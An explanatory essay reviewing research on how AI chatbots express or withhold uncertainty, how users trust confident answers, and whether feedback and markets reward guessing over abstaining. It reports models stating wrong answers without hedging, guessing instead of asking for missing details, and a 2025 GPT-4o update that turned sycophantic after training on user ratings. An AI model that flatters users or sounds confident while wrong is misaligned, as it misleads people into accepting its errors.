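In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked 142 factual questions of five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they hedged and 40.2% of the time when they did not.

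So a hedge does mean something, but its absence means very little, because two in five of the unhedged answers were wrong. The AUROC was 0.56. To see why it is so low, take a random wrong answer and a random right one. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives these chances:

| Which of the two is hedged? | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Only the wrong one | 22% |
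| Only the right one | 8% |
| Both or neither | 70% |

In 70% of pairs, hedging doesn't distinguish the two answers, so the choice between them is a random guess. That gives 22% plus half of 70%, or 57%. The published figure is slightly lower because it also accounts for emphatic phrases such as "definitely". Someone who checked only the hedged answers would check about 17% of all the answers and find about 25% of the errors.

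Steyvers and colleagues measured models' internal probabilities and found an AUC of at least 0.75. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models and questions differ, but the gap suggests that models' hedges could be much more informative than they are.

The 75.3% may not apply to chatbots in general. The system prompt told the models to be concise, the reasoning models ran on their lowest effort setting, and half of the prompts lacked information the model needed. The researchers also counted words such as "likely" as unhedged, although a reader might well take them as a sign of doubt. The two researchers who scored the answers at first agreed only moderately about which wording was uncertain, so they reread the definitions and scored the wording again.

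An AI's hedging can do harm if it is a weak sign of error and people treat it as a strong one. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people looked up most of the hedged answers and relied on most of the others. With the models in *Wrong with Confidence*, looking up the hedged answers would be sensible, but relying on the others would mean accepting about three quarters of the models' errors.

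### Confidence that nobody stated

People also judge an AI's confidence by more than its words. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to watch humans or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each one seemed. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants thought both were more confident when they responded quickly or seemed to find the decision easy, even when that was unjustified. A chatbot may invent an expansion of the abbreviation PGGB as quickly as it gives a correct one, so its speed could make the invention seem more certain than it is.

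Conversational style has a similar effect. McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people each sent one prompt to a supposed health assistant and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who used a more conversational version found it more credible. Preferring a conversational style is different from preferring certainty, since a chatbot can be chatty and still express doubt, but a developer who made a chatbot friendlier to please its users would also make its errors more believable.

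Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and others got a button for checking it. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. This suggests that standing warnings that chatbots can make mistakes may not reduce trust either. They appear beside every answer, right or wrong, so they give users no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

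The same hedge can have different effects depending on how certain the AI usually sounds. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *REL-A.I.* (2024) reports three experiments, each with 50 people, in which participants decided whether to rely on several AI agents in a trivia game. Participants relied less on an agent that used a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", if it usually sounded certain than if it usually sounded doubtful. People seem to compare a phrase with the way the agent usually talks. A mild phrase can therefore be enough to warn users of a chatbot that rarely hedges, while a chatbot that hedges constantly would need a stronger one.

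*REL-A.I.* also found that adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. Participants who thought an agent was more competent relied on it about 30% more. This is a correlation, and they may have thought the agent competent and relied on it for the same reason.

### Asking instead of guessing

When a question leaves something out, a chatbot can ask for the missing detail instead of guessing or giving up. For the PGGB question, asking where the user had seen the abbreviation would probably have led to the right answer within a minute.

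The models that Sadi and colleagues tested did this for only 33.7% of the prompts with a missing detail, and the rate hardly varied between models. They answered most of the other prompts, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed. Removing the detail raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, yet the models hedged their wrong answers about as often as before. Binary grading may contribute to this, but the study didn't test the cause.

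Clarifying questions should be easier to sell than hedges, because they make a chatbot seem attentive rather than ignorant. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect users by giving 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making recommendations. Each participant went through three scenarios, and in two of them the recommendations broke one requirement stated in the instructions. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the user would rather install it personally or have someone else do it.

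People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted them unchanged, errors included. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, if someone wants the lock installed and the recommendation includes installation but schedules it too late, the assistant still seems to have paid attention to that point. Yet these participants didn't trust the assistant more in general than the other group did, so a survey about trust wouldn't have revealed the change in behaviour.

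These users may have had good reason to be more satisfied, since the assistant used their answers to make recommendations that suited them better in some respects. The experiment also held the number of errors constant, whereas real clarifying questions can prevent errors. If they prevent more errors than users miss by checking less, users gain overall. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens.

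Their pilot study suggests that users already do little checking. Each of 21 people saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and one noticed the factual error. Clarifying questions help only when the user has the missing information. If neither the model nor the user knows someone's birthday, the model still has to guess, hedge or abstain.

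### Who still admits to not knowing?

An AI's confidence could also affect how willing people are to admit they don't know something. The psychologist Valerio Capraro and his colleagues studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which hadn't been peer reviewed when he discussed it with IBM's newsletter, IBM Think. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could answer or decline, and some could ask an AI model for advice.

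Without AI, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first study and 44% in a replication. With access to AI, they declined 6% and 3%. Accuracy also fell, from 27.5% among people working alone to 9.2% among those with access to AI. Capraro told IBM Think that this looked more like handing over the judgment altogether than weighing a second opinion. When the adviser is human, people usually move only part of the way towards the adviser's view.

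The researchers chose questions that the AI answered wrongly almost every time without being told to lie. This let them separate the effect of consulting an AI from the benefit of good advice. The design makes it clear that the advice misled people, but it also limits what the result means. Someone who finds that a chatbot is usually right about films has good reason to follow it instead of declining to answer, and a few selected questions can't show whether that policy works better over a year of ordinary use.

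In three further experiments, the researchers paid participants for correct answers, deducted money for wrong ones and gave nothing for declining, much like the error penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for models. These incentives made participants follow the AI less and answer more accurately. In two of the experiments, participants also declined more often, though still much less than people without AI. In the other, with 812 participants, the incentives did not significantly change how often they declined. People in that experiment who had neither AI nor money at stake declined only 17% of the time, a much lower rate than in the other experiments. Capraro and colleagues therefore found that people declined less often with AI in every experiment, but the size of the drop varied a good deal.

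The experiments used trivial questions with small stakes, so people might behave differently with a diagnosis or a contract. More importantly, the experiments didn't compare a confident AI with one that hedged, so they can't show whether people would have kept their own doubts if the AI had expressed some. In Villavicencio's experiment, the whole-answer and relation-level marks did lower people's confidence in their own answers, which suggests that an AI's displayed doubt can make users less sure too, but those people had to answer yes or no, with no option to decline.

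People's accounts of their everyday use are more reassuring, though they are weaker evidence than behavior. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. About 11% of those who used chatbots said unprompted that their trust depended on the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Such users set a stricter standard on their own when an answer has to be correct, which is also when a hedge would be most useful to them.

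## Does confidence still win when users can find out who was right?

People punish a confident adviser for being wrong, but only if they find out. Experiments with human advisers show this fairly clearly, and a large experiment with chatbot answers points the same way. But checking takes effort, and people check less when an adviser sounds sure. A chatbot can therefore win approval for guesses that do its users more harm than good, if enough of its errors go unnoticed.

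### A confident adviser who is wrong

Price and Stone (2004) studied how people judge advisers who predict whether a stock will rise or fall. They found that people thought the more confident advice was better, even when information about past accuracy suggested otherwise. Price and Stone called this the *confidence heuristic*.

Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) found what looks like the opposite when participants read about hypothetical eyewitnesses, some of whom turned out to be wrong. An error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to one who had sounded unsure. The researchers concluded that people assume an adviser's confidence is justified until they see evidence that it isn't, and then judge the adviser by how well confidence matches accuracy.

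Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the results differed because accuracy was easier to judge in the eyewitness studies. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, participants saw an adviser's answer and could revise their own. The researchers told them the adviser had seen a full-body picture, which gave them a good reason to listen. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of winning a $100 prize.

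The advisers were fictional, and each participant had only one. For the first five photographs, the adviser stated a confidence level, and participants then learned the person's true weight. The last column below is the chance of each record if the adviser's average confidence had been justified:

| Average stated confidence | First five answers | Chance of that record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | All right | 77% |
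| 95% | All wrong | About 1 in 3 million |
| 30% | All right | 0.2% |
| 30% | All wrong | 17% |

Confidence helped the advisers who were right, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the one who was confident and wrong. That adviser claimed to be 95% sure and was wrong five times in a row, which would almost never happen if the confidence were justified. Five misses in a row would be unremarkable for someone who claimed to be only 30% sure. Few chatbot users will ever see evidence as clear as five confident errors in a row, each followed by the right answer.

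In the second experiment, participants either got no feedback on the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers now persuaded people whether or not the advisers were right. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the adviser's performance data. This may be the more important result for chatbots, because a confident tone can keep people from discovering an error. Someone who hears "Perfect Guard Group Buy" stated flatly has less reason to look up PGGB than someone who hears it with a hedge.

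Some people distrust high confidence even when they don't know an adviser's track record. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. It also found that people took variation in an adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser who was less confident on average could look more expert if their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. If the same holds for chatbots, one that hedged some answers and stated others firmly might impress users more than one that always sounded sure.

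### Advisers competing for buyers

Sah's advisers followed a script, but real advisers can change how sure they sound, and have a reason to if confidence attracts customers. Radzevick and Moore tested this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) by having some participants try to sell their advice to others.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a 2009 New Scientist report on what was probably the same work or an early version of it. The market ran for eight rounds, and each round went like this:

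1. Four volunteers acted as advisers and estimated a person's weight from a photograph, stating how confident they were.
2. The buyers saw how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen.
3. Each buyer bought advice from one of the four.
4. The buyers guessed the weight and earned cash if they were right.

The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on. An adviser who lost buyers to a more confident rival could win them back by claiming even more confidence. If all four did this, none would gain an advantage, but buyers would get four inflated claims.

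In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before. But their preference for confidence was stronger, so an adviser with a poor record could still do well by sounding certain.

When each buyer in another version had only one adviser and just decided whether to buy, the escalation in precision disappeared. According to the 2011 paper, these advisers were still overconfident and their overconfidence still helped them sell, so competition made the problem worse but didn't create it. A third study found that competition also drove overconfidence when advisers differed in quality.

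Moore pointed out that it often makes sense for buyers to follow the most confident person, because people do give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. Confidence becomes an unreliable cue when sellers discover that they can fake it.

Chatbot Arena resembles the market with four advisers, since voters see rival answers side by side. Asking a single chatbot is closer to the paired version, where overconfidence was milder. The comparison is inexact because the human advisers could adjust their claims after every round, while a chatbot's tone comes mostly from training, so any escalation in confidence would happen from one model to the next. The buyers also had to choose an adviser before seeing the advice, so they had little to judge by except confidence and past results.

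### Revealing whether a chatbot was right

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a similar test with chatbot answers. They showed each of 5,151 American adults, all regular AI users, a screenshot of one question and answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a dangerous starting dose, five times the correct one.

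Some participants saw only the chatbot's answer. Others also saw a confidence indicator (a high or low label, a more prominent bubble, or a figure of 85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

Here is how accurate people thought the answers were before they learned the truth, among those who saw some indication of confidence:

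| Answers compared | Average rating (out of 5) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 3.62 |
| Shown with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Shown with low confidence | 3.62 |

A sign of high confidence raised the rating as much as being right did. Both effects were small, and participants thought even the wrong answers were fairly accurate.

Once people learned whether an answer was right, that affected their trust more than anything else. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Before people found out, confidence labels and source icons had produced slightly more trust than percentages. Afterward, the type of indicator made no significant difference.

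Warren and colleagues argue that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the chatbot had expressed high confidence and by 0.41 when it had expressed low confidence, and the gap depended on whether the answer was right. But high confidence had initially raised an answer's perceived accuracy by the same amount as the extra fall, about 0.15 points. Participants may have mostly withdrawn the credit they had given the chatbot for sounding sure, rather than penalizing it further.

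Warren's team also interviewed eight young chatbot users, who predicted a stronger reaction than the experiment found. They generally thought that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, and that high confidence in a wrong one would be serious. One 17-year-old said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. The experiment measured opinions after a single screenshot, so it can't show whether anyone would stop using AI.

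The experiment also skipped the hardest step, finding out whether the answer was right, because the researchers told everyone. The participants hadn't asked the question, couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make. The experiment is good evidence that learning the truth matters far more than how an answer is labelled, but it doesn't show how often users learn the truth.

### A week of earnings forecasts

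Gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps, find out every day whether a forecast of their earnings was right. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 of them a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The researchers asked each driver to use it on seven days within two weeks, and 33 completed all seven. The tool was much simpler than a chatbot, since its estimates were averages of what other drivers had earned at the same hours.

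Drivers' experience with the tool's forecasts affected whether they kept using it. They trusted the tool more on days when they thought they had earned at least as much as it had estimated (about 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 on other days). They were also about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it, even after the researchers accounted for trust.

However, this comparison groups forecasts that were about right with forecasts that were too low. Drivers reported earning about what the tool had estimated on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%. A tool built to underestimate earnings would have scored better by this measure. Feedback of this kind penalizes overestimates, but it doesn't necessarily reward calibration.

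Each driver saw one of four designs. The plain one gave a single estimate for the week, and another gave an estimate for each day. A third added a range, from what drivers earned in a bad week to what they earned in a good one. The last kept the range but replaced "it is estimated that you will earn" with wording about what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average".

| Design | Trust before use (out of 5) | Trust during use (out of 5) | Kept relying on the tool |
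| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% |

(The last two columns are adjusted for how the drivers' earnings turned out, so the differences between designs mean more than the levels.)

Before anyone had used the tool, people trusted it more when it gave a range than when it gave a single figure, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had predicted. The hedged wording removed that advantage. People may therefore like to know how uncertain an outcome is but dislike wording that makes the adviser seem less committed to the forecast. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between impersonal hedges and "I'm not sure". But the hedge here was mild, and "on average" could have lowered drivers' trust simply because it made the estimate less personal.

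Drivers trusted the hedged version least during use, yet relied on it significantly more than on the plain weekly estimate. They may have been less disappointed because they expected less. The result may also reflect dropouts, since the measure counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool, and fewer people dropped out of the groups with daily estimates or hedged ranges. With only about 13 drivers per design, a few dropouts could have produced much of the difference. By the end, trust didn't differ significantly between the designs.

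### How often do users question an answer?

Most chatbot users have to check an answer to find out whether it was right, whereas drivers learn what they earned without trying. In 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users, and almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time but not always. Fourteen said they always did, and 39 said they never did. About four in five had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

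The evidence from conversation records is less flattering. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied about 98,000 conversations that people had shared publicly or allowed researchers to collect. Most were with ChatGPT, the rest with Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. They had a language model label the user's reply to each answer as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it with an objection or correction.

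Users sent 368,644 messages in response to a checkable claim or recommendation. They checked or challenged it in 28.7% of those messages and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

It would be a mistake to treat 28.7% as the share of errors that users catch. The records don't show whether the answers were right, and a user who asks "Are you sure?" may get the same error back with more conviction. On the other hand, the records miss people who looked something up elsewhere, clicked on a source or closed the chat in disgust. People who share their conversations may not be typical either. (One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with about nine in ten of those for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed.)

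Users also varied widely in how often they questioned answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. An average can therefore combine a few people who dispute nearly everything with many who dispute very little, and a developer who looks only at the average would see mostly approval.

Hedges made little difference to how often users checked or challenged answers. The ratio of checks to acceptances was about 10% higher after hedged answers than after others, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 4% higher. These are correlations, and hedged answers may also differ in many other ways. Still, they don't suggest that ordinary hedges prompt much checking, at least within the conversation.

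Checking is also harder when an answer gives no source. Biswas and Lin's software found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.3%. In a small sample, only about two thirds of the appeals it flagged were real. After correcting for that, about 16 answers appealed to authority for every one that gave a web address, though the records may have lost some links that users saw.

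### Errors that stay hidden

Economists distinguish goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, once they have used it. They may never be able to judge a *credence good*. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair usually can't tell whether the car needed it, and someone who gets over a cold after taking a supplement for a week can't tell whether the supplement helped.

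A chatbot can supply both experience goods and credence goods. Code that crashes is an experience good because the user discovers the error by running it. An answer about PGGB is also an experience good if the user then tries to install the program and finds that the name "Perfect Guard Group Buy" doesn't help. But a user who only wanted to understand a passing mention of PGGB may never discover the mistake. Medical advice is often a credence good because people can recover despite bad advice or stay ill despite good advice, so the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the advice was right.

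The conversation records fit this distinction only partly. Of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. But 12.4% of those that began with a request for information were also in that tenth, although facts are often harder to test than code. Users may also question technical answers more because those answers are wrong more often.

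People seem to want help most where answers are hardest to check. In Warren's survey, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. In the experiment, participants trusted medical answers less than other answers, both before and after learning the truth. General wariness is sensible, but it lowers trust in good medical answers as well as bad ones, so it does little to reward a chatbot for being right.

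### When feedback favours a guess

A small calculation shows how hidden errors can distort feedback. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of being right and can either guess or abstain. The user values the results as follows:

- An answer that the user believes is right is worth 1.
- An error that the user detects costs 3.
- An abstention is annoying and costs 0.2.

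Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the user finds out that a wrong answer was wrong. When an error goes undetected, the user believes the answer was right and credits the model with 1. The average value of a guess in the user's eyes is therefore

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × [(1 − d) × 1 − d × 3] = 1 − 2.8d.

The user prefers the guess to an abstention when 1 − 2.8d > −0.2, that is, when d is below 1.2/2.8, or about 43%.

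Now suppose that an error does the same harm whether or not the user traces it back to the chatbot. The true value of a guess is then 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, far worse than the −0.2 of an abstention. The detection rate changes the user's opinion of the guess but not the harm it does:

| Detection rate | Guess, in the user's eyes | Guess, in truth | Abstention | Feedback favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
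| 0% | 1.00 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Guessing |
| 25% | 0.30 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Guessing |
| 40% | −0.12 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Guessing |
| 50% | −0.40 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Abstaining |
| 100% | −1.80 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Abstaining |

If users caught every error, their feedback would favour answering only when the model was more than 70% likely to be right, which is the correct threshold for these values. (The threshold is 75% on an exam that deducts 3 points for an error. It is lower here because abstaining is also penalised.) If users caught half of the errors, the threshold would fall to 40%. If they caught fewer than 30%, their feedback would favour guessing even if the model were never right.

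In the example, tone matters because it can change the share of errors users catch. Suppose users catch 50% of errors when a model states its guesses cautiously but only 40% when it states them firmly, as one might expect from people's reluctance to check Sah's confident advisers. Feedback would then favour abstaining over guessing cautiously, but guessing firmly over abstaining, even though the model knows the same amount in both cases.

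The timing of the feedback matters too, because users asked to rate an answer as soon as it appears can almost never tell whether it is right, unless they already know the subject. Warren's participants rated wrong answers nearly the same as right ones until they learned the truth. Ratings collected a week later might be quite different, though many users would have forgotten the question by then.

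The penalty of 3 for a detected error is plausible. In Warren's experiment, learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust about three times as much as learning that it was right raised it. But trust on a five-point scale isn't the same as value to a user, and the example leaves out reputation because it treats each answer separately. Someone who catches one error may doubt later answers, tell colleagues or stop using the chatbot. If these effects raised the penalty from 3 to 10, feedback would favour guessing only while the detection rate was below about 16%.

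Competition could, however, favor confident answers, because "I don't know" may annoy users more when a rival chatbot answers the same question confidently. If this raised the penalty for abstaining from 0.2 to 1, the break-even detection rate would rise from 43% to 71%. Users also never see the error that an abstention prevented, so they get no evidence that it was useful.

Published tests can partly make up for users' failure to catch errors. The people who run a test know the correct answers, so they catch nearly all of a model's errors, and buyers can then compare models' error rates without catching any mistakes themselves. But this helps only if the test counts errors separately from abstentions and its questions resemble the buyers' own.

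## Would a company lose customers by selling a model that admits doubt?

Wei Xing, a University of Sheffield lecturer, thinks a company would lose customers by selling a model that admits doubt. Responding to OpenAI's research in The Conversation in September 2025, he argued that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users accustomed to always getting an answer "would likely abandon such systems rapidly". He also argued that measuring uncertainty takes much more computing, which would raise the company's costs. Tangermann's Futurism article about this argument, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, presents it as a finding but adds no data on customers.

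Xing may well be right that people dislike bare refusals, but his 30% isn't an estimate of how often a careful chatbot would refuse, and a company can avoid much of the extra cost. OpenAI's trouble with two ChatGPT updates in 2025 shows that what users like can influence the company. But those users mostly wanted flattery, warmth and familiar models, which is different from wanting certainty.

### Thirty percent of what?

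Xing took the 30% from Kalai and colleagues' analysis of rare facts in training data. That analysis gives a minimum error rate for pretrained models on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues didn't count real queries, and a model asked to shorten an email or fix a spreadsheet formula has little reason to say "I don't know".

Even for factual questions, how often a model needs to abstain depends on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus.

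An abstention rate of 30% would be too low for deliberately hard questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's default chat model got 47% of SimpleQA's questions wrong without web search and left about 7% unanswered. To avoid even two thirds of those errors, it would have to abstain on more than 30% of the questions. A chatbot whose users mostly want help with writing would abstain far less often.

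### The cost of checking

The argument about computing costs applies to the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which needs about three model calls instead of one. Tripling the computation would be expensive for a company that handles millions of queries a day.

But a company doesn't have to check every query. For example, if it checked only the 20% of queries most likely to produce an invented fact, the average would rise from 1 call per query to 1.4. It would also need a way to pick out those queries without much computation, and that method might miss some.

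A model can also learn to abstain in a single response. Wei and colleagues rewarded a small Llama model for abstaining, and it did so without comparing a second answer. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA without any check. The extra cost is then mainly for training, which the company pays for once. Adding checks can still help, as it did for the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested.

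Companies already pay for extra computing when they think the result is worth it. For example, ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, and reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. Xing accepts that checking would be worth the expense in critical business operations and economic infrastructure, where an error costs far more than the computing. His cost argument concerns consumer chat, where most users pay little or nothing for each answer.

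### Ways to avoid a bare refusal

Xing's prediction assumes that a model either gives a confident answer or says "I don't know". OpenAI's guidelines for its models allow much more than that. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives examples of good and bad responses, including these:

| Request | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The population of Paraguay | Search the web and give a dated estimate | Present an old census figure as current |
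| The MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a code that software computes from the word) | Express doubt and recommend a tool that computes it | Give a wrong code, even after "I believe" |
| The purpose of a pill in a blurry photo | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess that it's ibuprofen, or just decline |
| Why one company wants to buy another | Give the reported reasons and note that neither company has confirmed them | State a reason as fact, or say only that it's hard to know |

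In the last two examples, OpenAI counts both the confident guess and the unhelpful refusal as violations. So the company agrees with Xing that a bare "I don't know" is often poor service, but doesn't conclude that the model should bluff.

The Model Spec also ranks outcomes by tone as well as correctness:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

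The ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because a hedged guess might turn out to be either better or worse than no answer. That depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm an error would do. OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high but doesn't assign numbers. With some invented ones, the ranking produces a definite policy:

| | Film trivia | Drug dose |
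| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of no answer | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a hedged wrong answer | −0.2 | −1 |
| Value of a confident wrong answer | −0.5 | −3 |
| **Abstain if the chance of being right is** | below 20% | below 56% |
| **Hedge if it is** | 20% to 60% | 56% to 91% |
| **Answer plainly if it is** | above 60% | above 91% |

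If a guess about a film is 50% likely to be right, hedging is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which beats both a plain answer (0.25) and no answer (0). For a guess about a drug dose with the same odds, hedging is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, which is worse than no answer, so the model should abstain and perhaps suggest asking a pharmacist. A chatbot with this policy would rarely refuse a trivia question, so people who use it mostly for trivia would have little reason to leave.

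Hedges have a commercial cost too. A company that chose its wording by how much people liked it would probably pick "It's not clear" over "I'm not sure", although the second improved the decisions of Kim's participants more.

### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

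Before the launch, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. This makes the episode better evidence about customers than a laboratory rating, because businesses care directly about whether customers return.

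Once everyone had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, and the company began to withdraw it within days. Fortune quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who guessed that this was a "New Coke phenomenon". New Coke was a reformulated drink that did well in taste tests but sold badly. People might likewise enjoy a little flattery in a short comparison but tire of it later. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

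But the complaints don't prove that the update was losing customers. The people who complained online may have differed from those who quietly came back each day, and OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to learn how many would have left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at the time that the restored version was also too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

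Flattery also differs from confidence. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential", which is flattering but not very confident. The way OpenAI made the decision does carry over to abstention, though. If users give "I don't know" a thumbs-down because they wanted an answer, training on those ratings will make the model guess more, and that model may well do better in an A/B test that lasts a few days.

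A rise in hallucinations might not have stopped the launch either. OpenAI wrote that it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block future launches, even when A/B tests look good.

### Did users reject GPT-5 for its doubts?

GPT-5, released in August 2025, looks like a natural test of Xing's prediction. OpenAI advertised it partly on reliability, and some of its versions abstained more than the models they replaced. Many users were furious. But the version that most people talked to hardly abstained more than before, as the system card's results on SimpleQA show (the last column is what remains after correct and wrong answers):

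| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| GPT-5, default chat model | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5, small thinking model | 22% | 26% | 52% |

(OpenAI ran these tests without web search. The figures for the small models differ somewhat from those that Kalai and colleagues measured later.)

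Only the small thinking model became much more likely to abstain. ChatGPT switched users to small models when they reached their usage limits, so most people would have noticed little difference in how often it abstained, especially since it could search the web.

Sycophancy changed much more. In early A/B tests, it was 69% less common in the default model's responses to free users than with GPT-4o, and 75% less common in responses to paying users. Users who liked being praised would have noticed the drop quickly.

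The complaints fit this explanation better than they fit Xing's. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users had become attached to GPT-4o and objected that GPT-5 didn't behave socially like it. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* mentions slow responses, basic errors and the loss of the older model. OpenAI had also replaced the menu for choosing a model with software that chose for users. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, this broke some users' carefully built workflows, and several people said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

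Two studies looked at what people wrote about in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that about 13% mentioned depending on the model for practical purposes, such as work. Others objected to losing the choice of whom to "talk to". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts by theme. The largest group, about 30% of the posts it could classify, dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o and how OpenAI had handled the controversy. The campaigners aren't typical customers, but they are the most likely to explain why they disliked the new model.

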